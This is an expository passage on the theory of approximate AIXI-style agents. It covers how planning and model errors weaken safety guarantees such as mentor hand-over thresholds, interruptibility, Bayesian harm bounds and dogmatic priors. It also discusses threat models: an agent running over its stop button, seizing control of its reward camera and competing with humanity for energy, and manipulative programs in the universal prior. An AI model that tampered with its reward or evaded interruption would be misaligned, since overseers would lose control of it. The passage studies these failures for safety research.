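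The agent's behavior with a benign model is less certain. Outside effects earn no reward, so neither an exact planner nor an ε-optimal one has an incentive to cause or avoid harm outside the room. If two texts earn the same reward and one would lead the operator to do something harmful after leaving the room, the exact planner may show either, because BoMAI breaks ties arbitrarily. An ε-optimal planner may choose the harmful text even when it earns slightly less reward.

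### Events that the agent must not cause

The theorem about Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent depends on worst-case values, so the relevant approximation is a policy whose worst-case value is within ε of the best. The agent must not cause an event E, and completing E very probably has a worst-case value of 0. The exact agent therefore prefers any plan whose worst-case value is positive, and asks its mentor if no such plan exists.

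An approximate planner can fail between these two cases. If the best worst-case value is 0.005 and the tolerance ε is 0.01, completing E is close enough to the best for the planner to choose it. The agent can avoid this by asking the mentor whenever the best worst-case value is ε or less. If the best value is above ε, any plan within ε of it has a positive worst-case value, so it can't begin by completing E. The theorem's bound then holds for the approximate planner too. However, an agent that never finds a plan with a worst-case value above ε will never stop asking.

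Golden Handcuffs needs an even smaller adjustment. In Ebtekar and Cohen's proof, the reward-maximising policy acts only when its best action is worth more than −1, and completing a sufficiently simple event is worth −1 or less.

An ε-optimal policy may take an action whose value is as low as −1 − ε. To rule out the event, the penalty L has to be large enough to lower the value that far. If the program that recognises the event and the fixed part of the construction take b bits together, this requires

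$$L+1\;\ge\;(2+\varepsilon)\,2^{b}$$

instead of 2·2^b. For b = 30 and ε = 0.01, L rises from about 2.147 billion to about 2.158 billion, which is an increase of half a per cent.

Even this increase is unnecessary if the override checks the value of the plan the agent will carry out, instead of the best possible value. A plan that begins by completing the event can't be worth more than the best plan that begins the same way, which is worth at most −1, so a mentor takes over. The theorem then holds for any planner, and bad planning only makes the agent hand over more often. If the plan is within 0.01 of the best, Ebtekar and Cohen's limit on the number of these hand-overs rises by about 1 per cent. Suwandi's analysis of approximate overrides also finds that a planning error can only lower the score the agent compares with the threshold, so it can't by itself make the agent skip a necessary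 hand-over.

All of this assumes that the agent knows the value of its plan. A program can only estimate that value, and a high estimate may fall later, when a short program that predicts a reward of −L finishes reproducing the history. In general, no program can certify that the value is above −1.

### Does a margin make a property robust?

Golden Handcuffs tolerates planning errors because completing a simple event reduces the agent's value by much more than the permitted error. A designer might try to give every safety property a similar margin by making unsafe choices much worse than safe ones.

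For a finite set of policies, Suwandi proves that such a gap is enough. A planner picks a policy with the best value if its errors are small compared with the gap between the best and next-best values. He points out that no gap exists among all randomised policies, because one can mix a good policy with a bad one in any proportion. Chance in the environment has the same effect. In the catastrophe example, taking a one-in-a-million risk once reduces the value by only a millionth, even though the catastrophe would destroy all of it. A margin can therefore rule out an action that is sure to cause a catastrophe, but not a long series of small risks.

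A larger penalty reduces the risk that a tolerance permits. Suppose the catastrophe in the example leads to a reward of −L forever instead of 0. A tolerance of 0.01 then permits a risk of about 0.0001/(L + 1) per step. With L = 1,000, the careless policy has a 99 per cent chance of surviving 100,000 steps, but a chance of only about e⁻¹⁰ of surviving 100 million. The penalty delays the catastrophe by a factor of a thousand but does not prevent it.

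That calculation keeps the tolerance at 0.01 while the range of rewards grows from 1 to 1,001, but a real planner's errors may grow with the range. Suwandi finds that, for predictions of a given quality, the distance from the override's threshold at which the right decision is guaranteed grows in proportion to L + 1. He adds that this doesn't show that a larger L is less safe, since L also changes the values and perhaps the policies. But errors that grow with the range can cancel the benefit of a larger L. Suppose an agent with Golden Handcuffs falls short of the best value by up to a fixed fraction f of the range. The permitted shortfall and the amount by which the 30-bit event lowers the agent's value are then both proportional to L + 1, so if f is more than about one in a billion, no L is large enough for the proof to work.

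A planner that estimates values from simulated futures, as MC-AIXI-CTW does, can also miss a penalty for a rare disaster. If a plan has a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, 25,000 simulations will contain no disaster about 97.5 per cent of the time. In those cases, the size of the penalty does not affect the planner's choice.

Some safety properties have no margin because they are based on indifference. BoMAI's planner is indifferent to the outside world, and a safely interruptible agent learns to act as if it will not be interrupted again. Destroying the interruptible agent's stop button does not change the reward it tries to maximise. If two routes through the warehouse are equally short and one runs over the button, even the exact agent may take that route.

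A penalty larger than the tolerance for damaging the button would make the agent take the other route. But if the agent also lost reward when people removed or replaced the button, it would have a reason to stop them. Indifference avoids such incentives, but any preference strong enough to outweigh the planner's errors may create new ones.

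## What happens when the agent plans with an approximate world model?

So far only the planner has been approximate, while the mixture ξ has been exact. A real agent would have to approximate ξ as well, for example with a neural network trained to make similar predictions. The network's errors can matter more than their average size suggests, because the planner looks for the plan with the highest predicted reward and so tends to find plans whose reward the network overestimates.

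### Learning from random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks to imitate Solomonoff's prior M. Their method works because running random programs produces samples from M, even though no program can calculate M's probabilities. They repeatedly generated a random program, ran it, and adjusted the network to give higher probabilities to the symbols that the program printed.

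The adjustment reduces the log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the network assigned to the symbol that occurred. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, and 1/4 gives two. No predictor has a lower average log loss over random programs than the mixture, so a network with the lowest possible average loss makes the mixture's predictions. The network's parameters stay fixed after training, so it adapts to a new sequence only by reading more of it, which takes the place of Bayesian updating.

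Some random programs run forever, so Grau-Moya and colleagues stopped each one after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols. As these limits grow, the distribution of the samples approaches M. The network also approaches M, but only if it can represent the distribution and training finds the right parameters. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic.

They also trained networks on sequences from random prediction suffix trees, for which context-tree weighting computes the exact mixture. On sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training, the largest Transformer (the type of network behind large language models) matched the exact mixture's predictions. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the Transformers failed, while LSTMs, an older type of network, did better.

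For random programs there is no exact answer to compare with, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used an upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff's method, calculated from the length of the program behind each sequence. All the networks had losses below this limit. That is a good result, because the networks never saw the programs, but it doesn't show how close they are to M. Many other programs may print the same sequence, so M's own loss may be far below the limit. The researchers write that they cannot guarantee their networks have the universality of Solomonoff's method.

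Several later papers describe the training of large language models as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. Suwandi lists these papers and notes that none of them certifies the error of any deployed model. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that a low log loss doesn't establish that a network weights programs as Solomonoff induction does, since the network can also reach a low loss by exploiting statistical regularities. The theorems below hold in either case, because they assume only that the network's log loss is close to the mixture's.

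### Accurate on average and wrong in rare environments

Li and Teng answer this question for pure prediction in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, a preprint from October 2026. They used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, then checked and revised them.

Let ρ be the trained predictor. Its training error η is the KL divergence between ξ and ρ, which equals the extra log loss of ρ compared with ξ, in bits per sequence. Here ξ is a normalised universal mixture, which contains only programs that never stop printing. For an environment μ, let S be the total expected squared error of ρ's predictions over an endless sequence. Li and Teng prove that

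$$S(\mu,\rho)=O\big(K(\mu)+\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}\big).$$

The first term is the familiar limit for the exact mixture. The second comes from the approximation and grows very quickly with the length of the environment's description. With η = 0.0001, it is about 0.1 for an environment that takes 10 bits to describe, 105 for 20 bits, and 107,000 for 30 bits. It overtakes the first term at about 18 bits. At 1,000 bits it is about 10²⁹⁷, which is too large for the limit to guarantee anything.

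The second term is so large because training counts each environment in proportion to its prior weight. A mistake that occurs only in an environment with a weight of one in a billion adds almost nothing to the average loss, however bad it is for an agent in that environment.

Li and Teng show that such mistakes are possible by constructing a predictor ρ that makes them. In their example, the environment μ always prints the same sequence, and ξ gives probability q to some opening stretch of it. The predictor ρ copies ξ everywhere except after this opening, where it treats the next N symbols of the sequence as coin flips. Under ξ, the opening occurs with probability q, and each coin-flip prediction then adds at most one bit of error, so the training error is at most qN. In μ the opening always occurs, and each coin-flip prediction has a squared error of 1/2. If q is 2⁻³⁰ and the training error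 can be at most η = 0.0001, ρ can make 107,374 such predictions in a row, with a total squared error of about 54,000. The exact mixture's total error would be at most about 21 in a 30-bit environment.

This matches the upper bound only if q is about as small as the weight of μ. Li and Teng find infinitely many environments where q is that small. Each of these environments opens with m ones, a zero, and m further bits that have no short description, so few other programs print the same opening.

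The expected extra error of ρ compared with ξ is much smaller if one draws μ from the prior. It is at most η·ln 2, or 0.00007 in the example. The error of 54,000 adds only 0.00005 to this average because it occurs in an environment with a weight of about one in a billion. A benchmark that averages over many tasks would not reveal that error.

The lower bound uses a different predictor for each environment. It shows that a low average loss doesn't rule out a large error in a particular rare environment. It doesn't show that one network fails badly in every environment, which would be impossible with such a small average error, or that training tends to produce such errors.

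One remedy is to include important environments more often in training. If a family of tasks makes up one millionth of the training data and η = 0.0001, Li and Teng bound the average extra error on that family at about 145, compared with a mixture made specially for it. If the family makes up 1 per cent of the data, with the same η, the bound falls to about 5. The choice of universal machine also matters. If programs for one machine need up to c extra bits to run on another, training a network on the first machine's programs and testing it on the second's may multiply η by 4ᶜ, which is about a million for c = 10.

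Another remedy is to change the training loss. If training squares each sequence's log loss before averaging, rare large losses count for more. The second term of the bound is then replaced by its square root, apart from a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length. For the 30-bit environment, that would reduce the second term from 107,000 to about 330, although η would then measure the excess in the squared loss.

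### When the agent chooses what to predict

Unlike a passive predictor, an agent influences which situations it meets, and its model may have been trained on data from a policy that acted differently. Suwandi extends Li and Teng's analysis to this case. His paper is a single-author preprint, also from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. Its upper bounds mostly combine standard inequalities, and its lower bound adapts Li and Teng's construction.

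In Suwandi's setting, each training episode lasts H steps. The environment comes from the prior, and a behaviour policy β chooses the actions. The network ρ learns to predict percepts from the history and the latest action. The training error η is again the extra log loss of ρ compared with ξ, now per episode and with β choosing the actions.

The agent will later follow some other policy π. The coverage ratio κ measures how much more often π reaches a situation than β does:

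$$\kappa_\pi=\max_{h,a}\frac{\text{probability that }\pi\text{ reaches }h\text{ and takes }a}{\text{probability that }\beta\text{ reaches }h\text{ and takes }a}$$

where ξ supplies the percepts in both cases. A large κ means poor coverage. If β flips a coin between two actions and π always takes the first, κ doubles with every step and is about a million after twenty. If β copies π for the whole of one episode in 100, κ is at most 100.

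By the transfer bound, the divergence between ξ and ρ under the new policy is at most κη. The divergence is a sum over situations of the network's local error in each situation times the probability of reaching it. Changing the policy does not change the local errors, and it multiplies each probability by at most κ. With κ = 100 and η = 0.0001, the divergence is at most 0.01 bits per episode.

In a single environment, the rarity of the environment and the rarity of the actions can multiply. The total squared error is then at most of order K(μ) + κη·2^K(μ). Suwandi proves that the error is as large as the second term, up to a constant factor, in infinitely many computable environments. In his construction, the percepts begin with one of Li and Teng's rare openings. The agent then takes a certain action r at every step, while β does so in only one episode in 100. If the network errs only after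 this combination, it can make 100 times as many bad predictions for the same training error, or about 10.7 million in the earlier example.

As in Li and Teng's proof, the bad model depends on the target environment. Suwandi also shows that for any one target and a fixed number of steps, a computable model can be nearly as bad, so requiring the model to be computable does not remove the problem. He leaves open whether limiting the model's size or running time would.

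The two kinds of rarity multiply only if the agent has already observed enough to identify its environment. Suppose μ has a weight of 1/1,000 and β takes some action in one episode in 100. If nothing observed so far distinguishes μ from the other environments, the factor is 100, because an error after the action would show up in all of them. If the percepts have already identified μ, the factor is 100,000. It is also 100,000 if the agent takes the rare action first and identifies μ afterwards, because its next prediction is still about a situation that training reached in only one episode in 100,000.

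### From wrong predictions to lost reward

By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence between two models is D bits, the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most the square root of D·(ln 2)/2. If the total reward in each episode is between 0 and 1, the same limit applies to the difference between the models' expected rewards. For κη = 0.01, the limit is about 0.059.

A planner that uses ρ may overestimate the policy it chooses by this amount and underestimate the best policy by the same amount. So if κ limits the coverage ratio of both policies, and the planner finds the best plan under ρ,

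$$V_\xi^{*}-V_\xi^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;\sqrt{2\ln 2\;\kappa\,\eta},$$

where π̂ is the chosen policy. With κ = 100 and η = 0.0001 bits, the loss is at most about 0.12. If the planner is also imprecise, its shortfall under ρ adds to the bound. The loss is measured under the mixture, so it may be larger in the true environment.

Because of the square root, reducing the bound tenfold requires a training error a hundred times smaller. Suwandi gives an example to show that the square root is necessary. A safe action succeeds with probability 0.5 and a risky one with probability 0.47, but the network predicts 0.53 for the risky one. If β takes the risky action in one episode in 100, the training error is about 0.0001 bits. The planner takes the risky action, which lowers its chance of success by 0.03, a quarter of the bound.

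Good coverage of the chosen policy is not enough. Suppose β always takes a safe action that succeeds half the time. Another action would succeed 90 per cent of the time, but the network predicts 10 per cent. The training error is 0 because β never tries that action. The planner chooses the safe action, which the network predicts correctly, and its probability of success is 0.4 lower than it could have been. The bound doesn't apply because κ is infinite for the policy that the planner rejected.

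A single situation that training never reached makes κ infinite, even if the agent will almost never reach it either. Suwandi therefore proves a second version for rare coverage failures. Choose any number c of at least 1, and let δ(c) be the probability, under ξ, that π enters a situation it reaches more than c times as often as β does. Then

$$\big|V_\xi^{\pi}-V_\rho^{\pi}\big|\;\le\;\delta_\pi(c)+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,c\,\eta}.$$

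The proof introduces a hybrid model that behaves like ξ until the agent first enters a poorly covered situation, and like ρ from then on. The hybrid differs from ξ only in episodes where this happens, which accounts for the first term, and from ρ only in well-covered situations, which accounts for the second. If c = 100 and the agent has a 1 per cent chance of entering a poorly covered situation, its value under ρ is off by at most 0.01 + 0.059, or about 0.07. The first term is unavoidable because the network may predict anything in a situation it has never seen.

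### The one action string that is wrong

In one of Suwandi's examples, the training error is tiny but the planner is certain to be misled. The agent takes 20 actions, each 0 or 1, and learns only at the end whether it has succeeded. Every string of actions succeeds half the time, except the string of 20 zeros, which succeeds a quarter of the time. The network is right about every other string but predicts that 20 zeros will succeed three quarters of the time.

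If β chooses its actions at random, it produces 20 zeros in one episode in 1,048,576. The network's error on this string is about 0.79 bits, so the training error is less than a millionth of a bit. A test of 10,000 random episodes would miss the string 99 per cent of the time. But the planner compares all the strings and chooses this one every time, because it looks better than the rest. Its success rate is therefore 1/4, but would be 1/2 with any other string.

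This doesn't contradict the bounds. The coverage ratio of the chosen policy is 2²⁰, so κη is about 0.79 and the first bound exceeds 1. The second version doesn't rule out the mistake either, because the agent enters a poorly covered situation in every episode. The value bound of Veness and colleagues also doesn't rule it out, because it concerns a model that keeps learning along the path a policy takes.

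A preference for simple hypotheses would not necessarily prevent the mistake. A sequence of twenty zeros has a very short description, but random behaviour almost never produces it. Suwandi uses this example to distinguish how simple an action sequence is from how well the data cover it.

An engineer could let the agent act, add those episodes to the training data, and train again. If 1 per cent of the new data came from the planner's policy, the error on the string would add about 0.008 bits to the log loss, which is enough to notice. Retraining could remove that error, but the planner would then search for the string that looks best under the new network, which may have a different error. Adding more training environments would not solve the problem if β kept choosing actions in the same way.

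### Deciding when to call the mentor

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, Golden Handcuffs, calls a mentor when the best expected value under ξ falls to −1, on a scale from −L to 1. If the agent uses ρ instead, it may call the mentor at the wrong times. Suwandi studies a finite-horizon version of this decision.

Let F be the best expected reward under ξ, and let θ be the threshold. Suppose that, for every policy the planner considers, the probabilities under ξ and ρ differ by at most b, and that the planner's estimate falls short of the best value under ρ by at most ζ. The approximate agent then makes the same decision as the exact one whenever

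$$|F-\theta|\;>\;(L+1)\,b+\zeta .$$

This margin is hard to achieve. With the earlier value of b = 0.059 and L = 1,000, it is about 59. Since F can't exceed 1, it can be at most 2 above the threshold of −1. The condition can therefore hold only when F is far below −1, and never for a decision to continue without the mentor. At this L, a margin below 2 requires b to be below 0.002, which for κ = 100 requires a training error of about 10⁻⁷ bits. The 30-bit event discussed earlier needs an L of about 2.1 billion, which would require a training error of about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰ bits.

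If the agent raises its threshold by (L+1)·b, it calls the mentor whenever the exact agent would, so it never misses a hand-over. But with b = 0.059 and L = 1,000, the new threshold is 58, and the agent calls the mentor at every step. The value of b also has to cover every policy the planner considers, so a single policy that leads to untested situations can raise b to 1.

These conditions apply to a decision at the start of an episode. Once the agent has reached some history h, the relevant error is the network's error from h onward. Suwandi proves that this error is at most η/p, where p is the probability of h in training. If η and p are both 0.0001, the error can be as large as one bit.

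The factor 1/p is unavoidable. Suppose the first percept is 1 with probability p, and the network assigns it the correct probability. After a 1, the second percept is always 0, but the network gives 0 a probability of 1/2. The error at that history is one bit, and the network's estimate of a reward that depends on the second percept may be off by 1/2. Yet the error averaged over episodes is p bits, which can be as small as we like.

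The training error does limit how many rare histories the network can get wrong. For any set of histories in which none continues another, the errors after each history, weighted by its probability, sum to at most η. So the network can be badly wrong after a few rare histories, but not after most. A mentor is most useful in situations unlike those in the training data, where p is small, and there is no guarantee where p is 0.

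Even an agent that always calls its mentor at the right time may act differently from the exact agent between calls. Suwandi shows this with the two equally likely environments from the previous section, where the exact planner takes action 0 and the approximate one takes action 1. With the threshold at 0, neither calls the mentor, because the exact planner's best value is 0.5 and the approximate planner's is, say, 0.51. Yet in the first environment, the exact agent fails with probability 0 and the approximate one with probability 1. The training error is only about 0.00014 bits, and it can be made smaller without changing the outcome.

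Suwandi stresses that this is not a counterexample to Golden Handcuffs under its own assumptions. Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem is about simple events that lower the value to −1 or less, and a raised threshold could still prevent those. If the value of a plan under ρ is more than (L+1)·b above −1, its value under ξ is above −1, so the plan can't begin by completing such an event. This argument needs a b that holds at the present history and accounts for the effect of 1/p. It also has not yet been extended to the full agent, which runs forever, may call its mentors many times, and uses a mixture that can lose probability.

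### Error and coverage that nobody can certify

The theorems about ρ assume episodes of a fixed length and mixtures without missing probability. Anyone extending them to AIXI's own mixture would first have to decide whether to interpret the missing probability as death or as ignorance. The fixed length matters because, as an earlier section explained, no single computable predictor can keep η bounded as the horizon grows.

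Nobody can yet establish that η is small for a trained network. An engineer can estimate the network's log loss, but η is the difference between that loss and the loss of ξ. If the network's loss is 300 bits per episode, η may be 0.0001 or 100, depending on how much of the loss is unavoidable even for ξ. Nobody knows how to calculate the unavoidable part when ξ is a universal mixture.

Theory does not close this gap. Li and Teng prove that, apart from errors due to the network's design and training, the chance of a large η falls exponentially with the number of training sequences. But the rate in their proof depends on the probability of the least likely sequence. Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiments on random programs used sequences of length 256 over 17 symbols, so that probability is at most 10⁻³¹⁵. The proof then gives no guarantee until the number of training sequences exceeds 10⁶⁰⁰,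 and the training runs used 64 million.

Limited memory sets a lower bound on η. Suppose the first percept is a coin flip and the second repeats it. A network that no longer retains the first percept when it predicts the second incurs a loss of one bit, which further training can't remove. The lower bound may be small for ordinary data even if the network lacks information it needs in some rare situation.

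Coverage is easier to measure in one respect, because the probabilities of the percepts cancel in the definition of κ. An engineer who knows both policies can therefore calculate the ratio for any given history from the action probabilities alone. But the planner's policy is unknown until the network exists, and training data from people come without action probabilities. If those people also knew something about the task that the recorded history leaves out, the assumptions fail. The probability δ(c) of a coverage failure also depends on ξ itself. Suwandi suggests experiments with small, finite sets of environments, where all these quantities can be calculated, to see how close trained networks come to the worst cases.

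### Bounding harm under the true theory

Suwandi compares an approximate model with a mixture. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) seek an upper bound on the probability of harm in the real world. An AI system would calculate this bound before each action and reject the action if the bound is too high.

They compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is true. The average of the members' predictions may be too optimistic if the member with the true theory is in a minority. The most pessimistic prediction is always a valid upper limit, but a single implausible theory could then block everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a theory that is both cautious and plausible. For data D and a proposed action x, they choose

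$$\tilde\tau=\arg\max_{\tau}\;P(\tau\,|\,D)\;P(\text{harm}\,|\,x,\tau,D)$$

and use the probability of harm under this theory as the limit. Suppose theory A has a posterior probability of 90 per cent and predicts harm with probability 0.01, theory B has 8 per cent and predicts 0.5, and theory C has 2 per cent and predicts certain harm. The products are 0.009, 0.04 and 0.02, so B sets the limit at 0.5. The average over all three theories is only about 0.07.

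If C is true, the limit of 0.5 is too low. Bengio and colleagues prove that such errors eventually stop if the observations are independent samples from the true theory and that theory is one of countably many distinct theories with positive prior weight. The errors stop because the posterior concentrates on the true theory, but the theorem provides no way to tell when they have stopped.

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because they depend on its earlier actions. Bengio and colleagues also study this case, with bounds that hold only with some probability. Such a bound is possible because the true theory's weight is unlikely ever to fall far, which is also why Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem holds. If the agent takes the highest risk predicted by any theory whose current weight is more than a hundredth of the true theory's starting weight, it has an upper limit on the true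 risk that holds at all times with 99 per cent probability. However, this method makes the agent cautious. If the true theory starts with a weight of 2⁻²⁰, the agent has to take into account every theory with a posterior probability above about one in 100 million, and one of them may predict harm from almost anything new.

This approach needs more than a network that imitates the mixture. Such a network would output only the average, 0.07 in the example, and nobody can recover B's prediction of 0.5 from that. Dividing the average by the posterior weight of the true theory does give a limit, but that weight is also unknown. Bengio and colleagues assume that a system can estimate the posterior well enough, and they list errors in these estimates among the open problems. They also leave how to collect data about harm to future work, and point out that an agent might try to reach states where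 harm occurs but isn't recorded.

Approximation errors are most serious when the estimated risk is small. With κ = 100 and η = 0.0001, the divergence between the mixture and the network can be 0.01 bits. That is enough for the network to assign a disaster a probability of one in a million when the mixture assigns it one in a thousand.

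## Do the failures proved of the ideal carry over to approximations?

An approximate model can break a safety guarantee by being wrong in one rare situation. Proofs that an ideal agent fails might not carry over to approximations either, because a program may be too limited to fail in the same way. Whether the failure carries over depends on which premises of the argument only the ideal agent meets.

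### A prior that punishes disobedience

Some universal machines give AIXI a dogmatic prior, which, as mentioned earlier, holds it to an arbitrary computable policy π. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct one from an ordinary universal mixture ξ:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\delta}{2}\,\xi ,$$

where δ is a small number and ν copies ξ until the agent deviates from π, after which every reward is 0. An agent that follows π never sees evidence against ν, so its belief in ν stays at 1/(1+δ). With δ = 0.01 that is about 99 per cent, and deviating is worth at most 0.0099 in the agent's eyes, even if it would really earn the maximum forever. AIXI therefore sticks to π for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from it. If π guesses a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, so does AIXI, which is worse than flipping a coin.

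The bad machine can look quite normal. With δ = 0.01, it can run every program written for the original machine after a prefix of only seven bits. The original machine needs a longer prefix to simulate the bad one, because that prefix has to describe π.

The argument doesn't require an incomputable agent. The construction above includes ξ itself among the hypotheses, which a computable mixture usually can't do. Leike's thesis removes that requirement by giving each environment a twin that penalizes deviation from π and shifting most of the prior weight to the twins. Leike and Hutter conclude that any Bayesian mixture over environments that react to the agent is vulnerable if its prior can be reweighted arbitrarily. The argument doesn't require exact planning either. If π earns 0.5, deviating from it falls at least 0.49 short of the best value under ξ′, so even a policy that is allowed to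 fall 0.4 short must still follow π.

The theorem shows that such priors exist, but it doesn't show that a sensible designer would choose one. MC-AIXI-CTW gives each bit a probability of 1/2 in a context it has never seen, so it starts with no particular bias against untried actions. It also takes random actions, and a single positive reward after a deviation would permanently refute ν.

A trained network is more vulnerable to this failure, because its training data take the place of the prior. If the data never include some action, the network may predict a reward of 0 for it, and a planner that relies on this prediction will never try the action and so never correct the error. The earlier example, in which a planner avoids an action with a 90 per cent success rate, shows a dogma of this kind arising by accident.

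A designer can also use this mechanism. The Golden Handcuffs agent has a prior that includes very large penalties, and the threat of them holds it back even though it never tests that threat. Unlike the dogmatic prior, which protects one policy chosen in advance, Golden Handcuffs discourages anything that a short program can single out as new.

### Exploring until something breaks

More exploration cures dogmatism, but it can harm the agent in environments with traps. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents whose value converges to the best possible value, with probability one, in every computable environment. It proves that for any event E, such an agent either causes E or eventually loses the ability to cause it. If E is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

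The proof first shows that the agent must repeat every computable plan infinitely often in every recurring situation that a program can recognise. Suppose instead that it carries out some plan only n times in such a situation. Another computable environment matches the true one until the plan has been carried out n + 1 times, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. The agent's experience is the same in both, so it also stops after n attempts in the second environment and misses the permanent reward, which contradicts the guarantee. If each attempt at some plan has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 459 attempts is about 1 per cent, and tends to zero as the attempts continue.

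The argument assumes that the true environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that had found such reward could stop exploring. A slightly weaker conclusion holds for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

No program satisfies the theorem's premise. Every deterministic program has an adversarial environment of the kind described earlier, in which it earns 0 reward forever. Against a randomised program with two actions, the environment can reward whichever action the program is less likely to take, which limits the program to about half of the available reward. The limit-computable agent that Leike and Hutter built from BayesExp has the weaker guarantee, so the theorem applies to the policy its calculation settles on, but not to a program that stops the calculation early.

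But the danger arises with as few as two possible environments, and the class of all computable environments only adds more cases of it. Suppose an agent faces a closed door. In one environment, opening it brings a permanent reward of 1, and in the other it destroys the agent. The agent can't tell which environment it is in until it opens the door. A program can easily be guaranteed to end up optimal in both environments, but any agent with this guarantee has to open the door in both. The guarantee still holds if the agent is destroyed, because no policy can do better from that point on.

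Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, a question he could settle only by jumping.

The result doesn't apply to AIXI itself, because AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal. In an example from the same paper, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards, except that with prior probability 1/2 it gives 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 at the start has a value of at least 0.5875, so the agent should explore. If it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that action 1 will ever give a reward drops to 1/103. Another attempt then has a value of at most 0.46, so the agent chooses action 0 instead. Cohen and colleagues find this reasonable, given what exploration leads to.

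So an approximation inherits this failure to the extent that it keeps the guarantee of learning everything. An engineer can drop that guarantee and let a mentor explore, as Cohen and colleagues do with an agent called Mentee, which is guaranteed only to match its mentor eventually. Random exploration at a slowly declining rate has no universal guarantee, but it will still fall into any trap that one or two wrong actions can trigger.

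### Taking control of the reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a capable enough agent would take control of whatever determines its reward. In their example, a box displays a number that says how well the world is going, a camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward. Two hypotheses fit all the data: the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera reads. The agent can tell them apart by holding a card marked "1" in front of the camera.

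Their argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human would.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the goal its designers intended.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs little under either of them.
5. If theory cannot rule out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
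6. A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a weaker one in a contest that can be won.

The last two make the trick with the card catastrophic. In Startup Daily, the researchers describe an agent that can always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids or human interference, and so competes with people for all the usable energy on Earth. Their article in The Decoder concludes that humanity would probably not survive if such an agent were deployed.

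AIXI meets the first two assumptions by definition, but neither requires a universal mixture, and none of the assumptions requires exact optimality. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 earns 0.8 per step and gives probability 1/2 each to the hypotheses that the box determines the reward and that the camera does. If the box does, the test wastes one step and loses 0.008. If the camera does, the agent can earn 1 per step forever, which gains 0.2. The expected gain from testing is 0.096, so a policy that never tests is not even 0.01-optimal. Testing is worthwhile as long as the camera hypothesis has a probability above about 4 per cent.

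Existing approximations avoid the problem mainly because they are weak. MC-AIXI-CTW predicts rewards from patterns in recent bits and cannot represent a camera as distinct from a box.

The best-known objection to extending these failures from the ideal to trained systems is Alex Turner's *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), which argues that reward in reinforcement learning adjusts a network's parameters, and that the resulting policy need not pursue reward. People can work out that a drug would feel intensely rewarding and still refuse it, because they foresee that it would change what they care about. A network trained by trial and error might refuse reward in the same way, but AIXI can't, since it maximises expected reward by definition, and neither can a program that plans explicitly with predicted rewards.

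Cohen has replied that the underlying motive makes little difference. The argument applies to any policy that does well by working out what brings reward and pursuing it, even if it pursues the reward only as a means to something else. How often training produces such a policy remains an open question, which the 2022 paper addresses by assumption rather than proof. Critics have also questioned the third assumption, because designers might give an agent the right bias, and have asked whether the later assumptions are enough for catastrophe. These disputes concern what people will build, and AIXI's incomputability does not affect them.

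### Programs with aims of their own

Paul Christiano raised a stranger possibility in his 2016 essay *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?* Some short programs in the prior simulate whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of these. They could work out that someone is using the universal prior to make important decisions, and arrange for an easily located part of their own universe to spell out correct predictions of that person's data. A program that outputs those predictions would gain weight as they came true, and the beings could then change the predictions when an error would serve their aims.

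These programs might outweigh the true hypothesis. Suppose it takes 500 bits to pick out our laws of physics and 300 more to say where in our universe the sensor is, for a total of 800. The beings also have to pick out our laws, but they can ignore every place where nobody makes important decisions, so finding the sensor might take them only 50 bits. Specifying their own universe and the place where they write their predictions might take another 100, for a total of 650. Their program would then start with 2¹⁵⁰ times the weight of the true one. These numbers are invented, and with others the true hypothesis would have more weight. Christiano's argument is informal, and it depends on the universal machine, since a machine with a short code for the sensor's location would remove most of the beings' advantage.

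One reply is that the damage is limited. If the data are deterministic, a predictor that always picks the more probable bit makes at most about 150 mistakes before the true hypothesis overtakes a rival with that lead. This limit is reassuring for weather forecasts but not where a single mistake could be fatal, and the beings would choose when to cause the mistakes.

A penalty on running time helps more. The speed prior S_Kt penalizes a program by the logarithm of its running time, in bits. Suppose a direct statistical model of the sensor's data needs 10¹² steps, and simulating a universe until intelligent life appears needs 10⁶⁰. The penalties are then 40 and 199 bits, a difference of 159 bits in the direct model's favor. However, a program that simulates our own universe from the beginning receives a similar penalty to the other simulation, so the direct model has to be good enough by itself.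 The penalty also grows by only one bit for each doubling of the running time, and a designer can't be sure that it exceeds the advantage that rival programs have without it.

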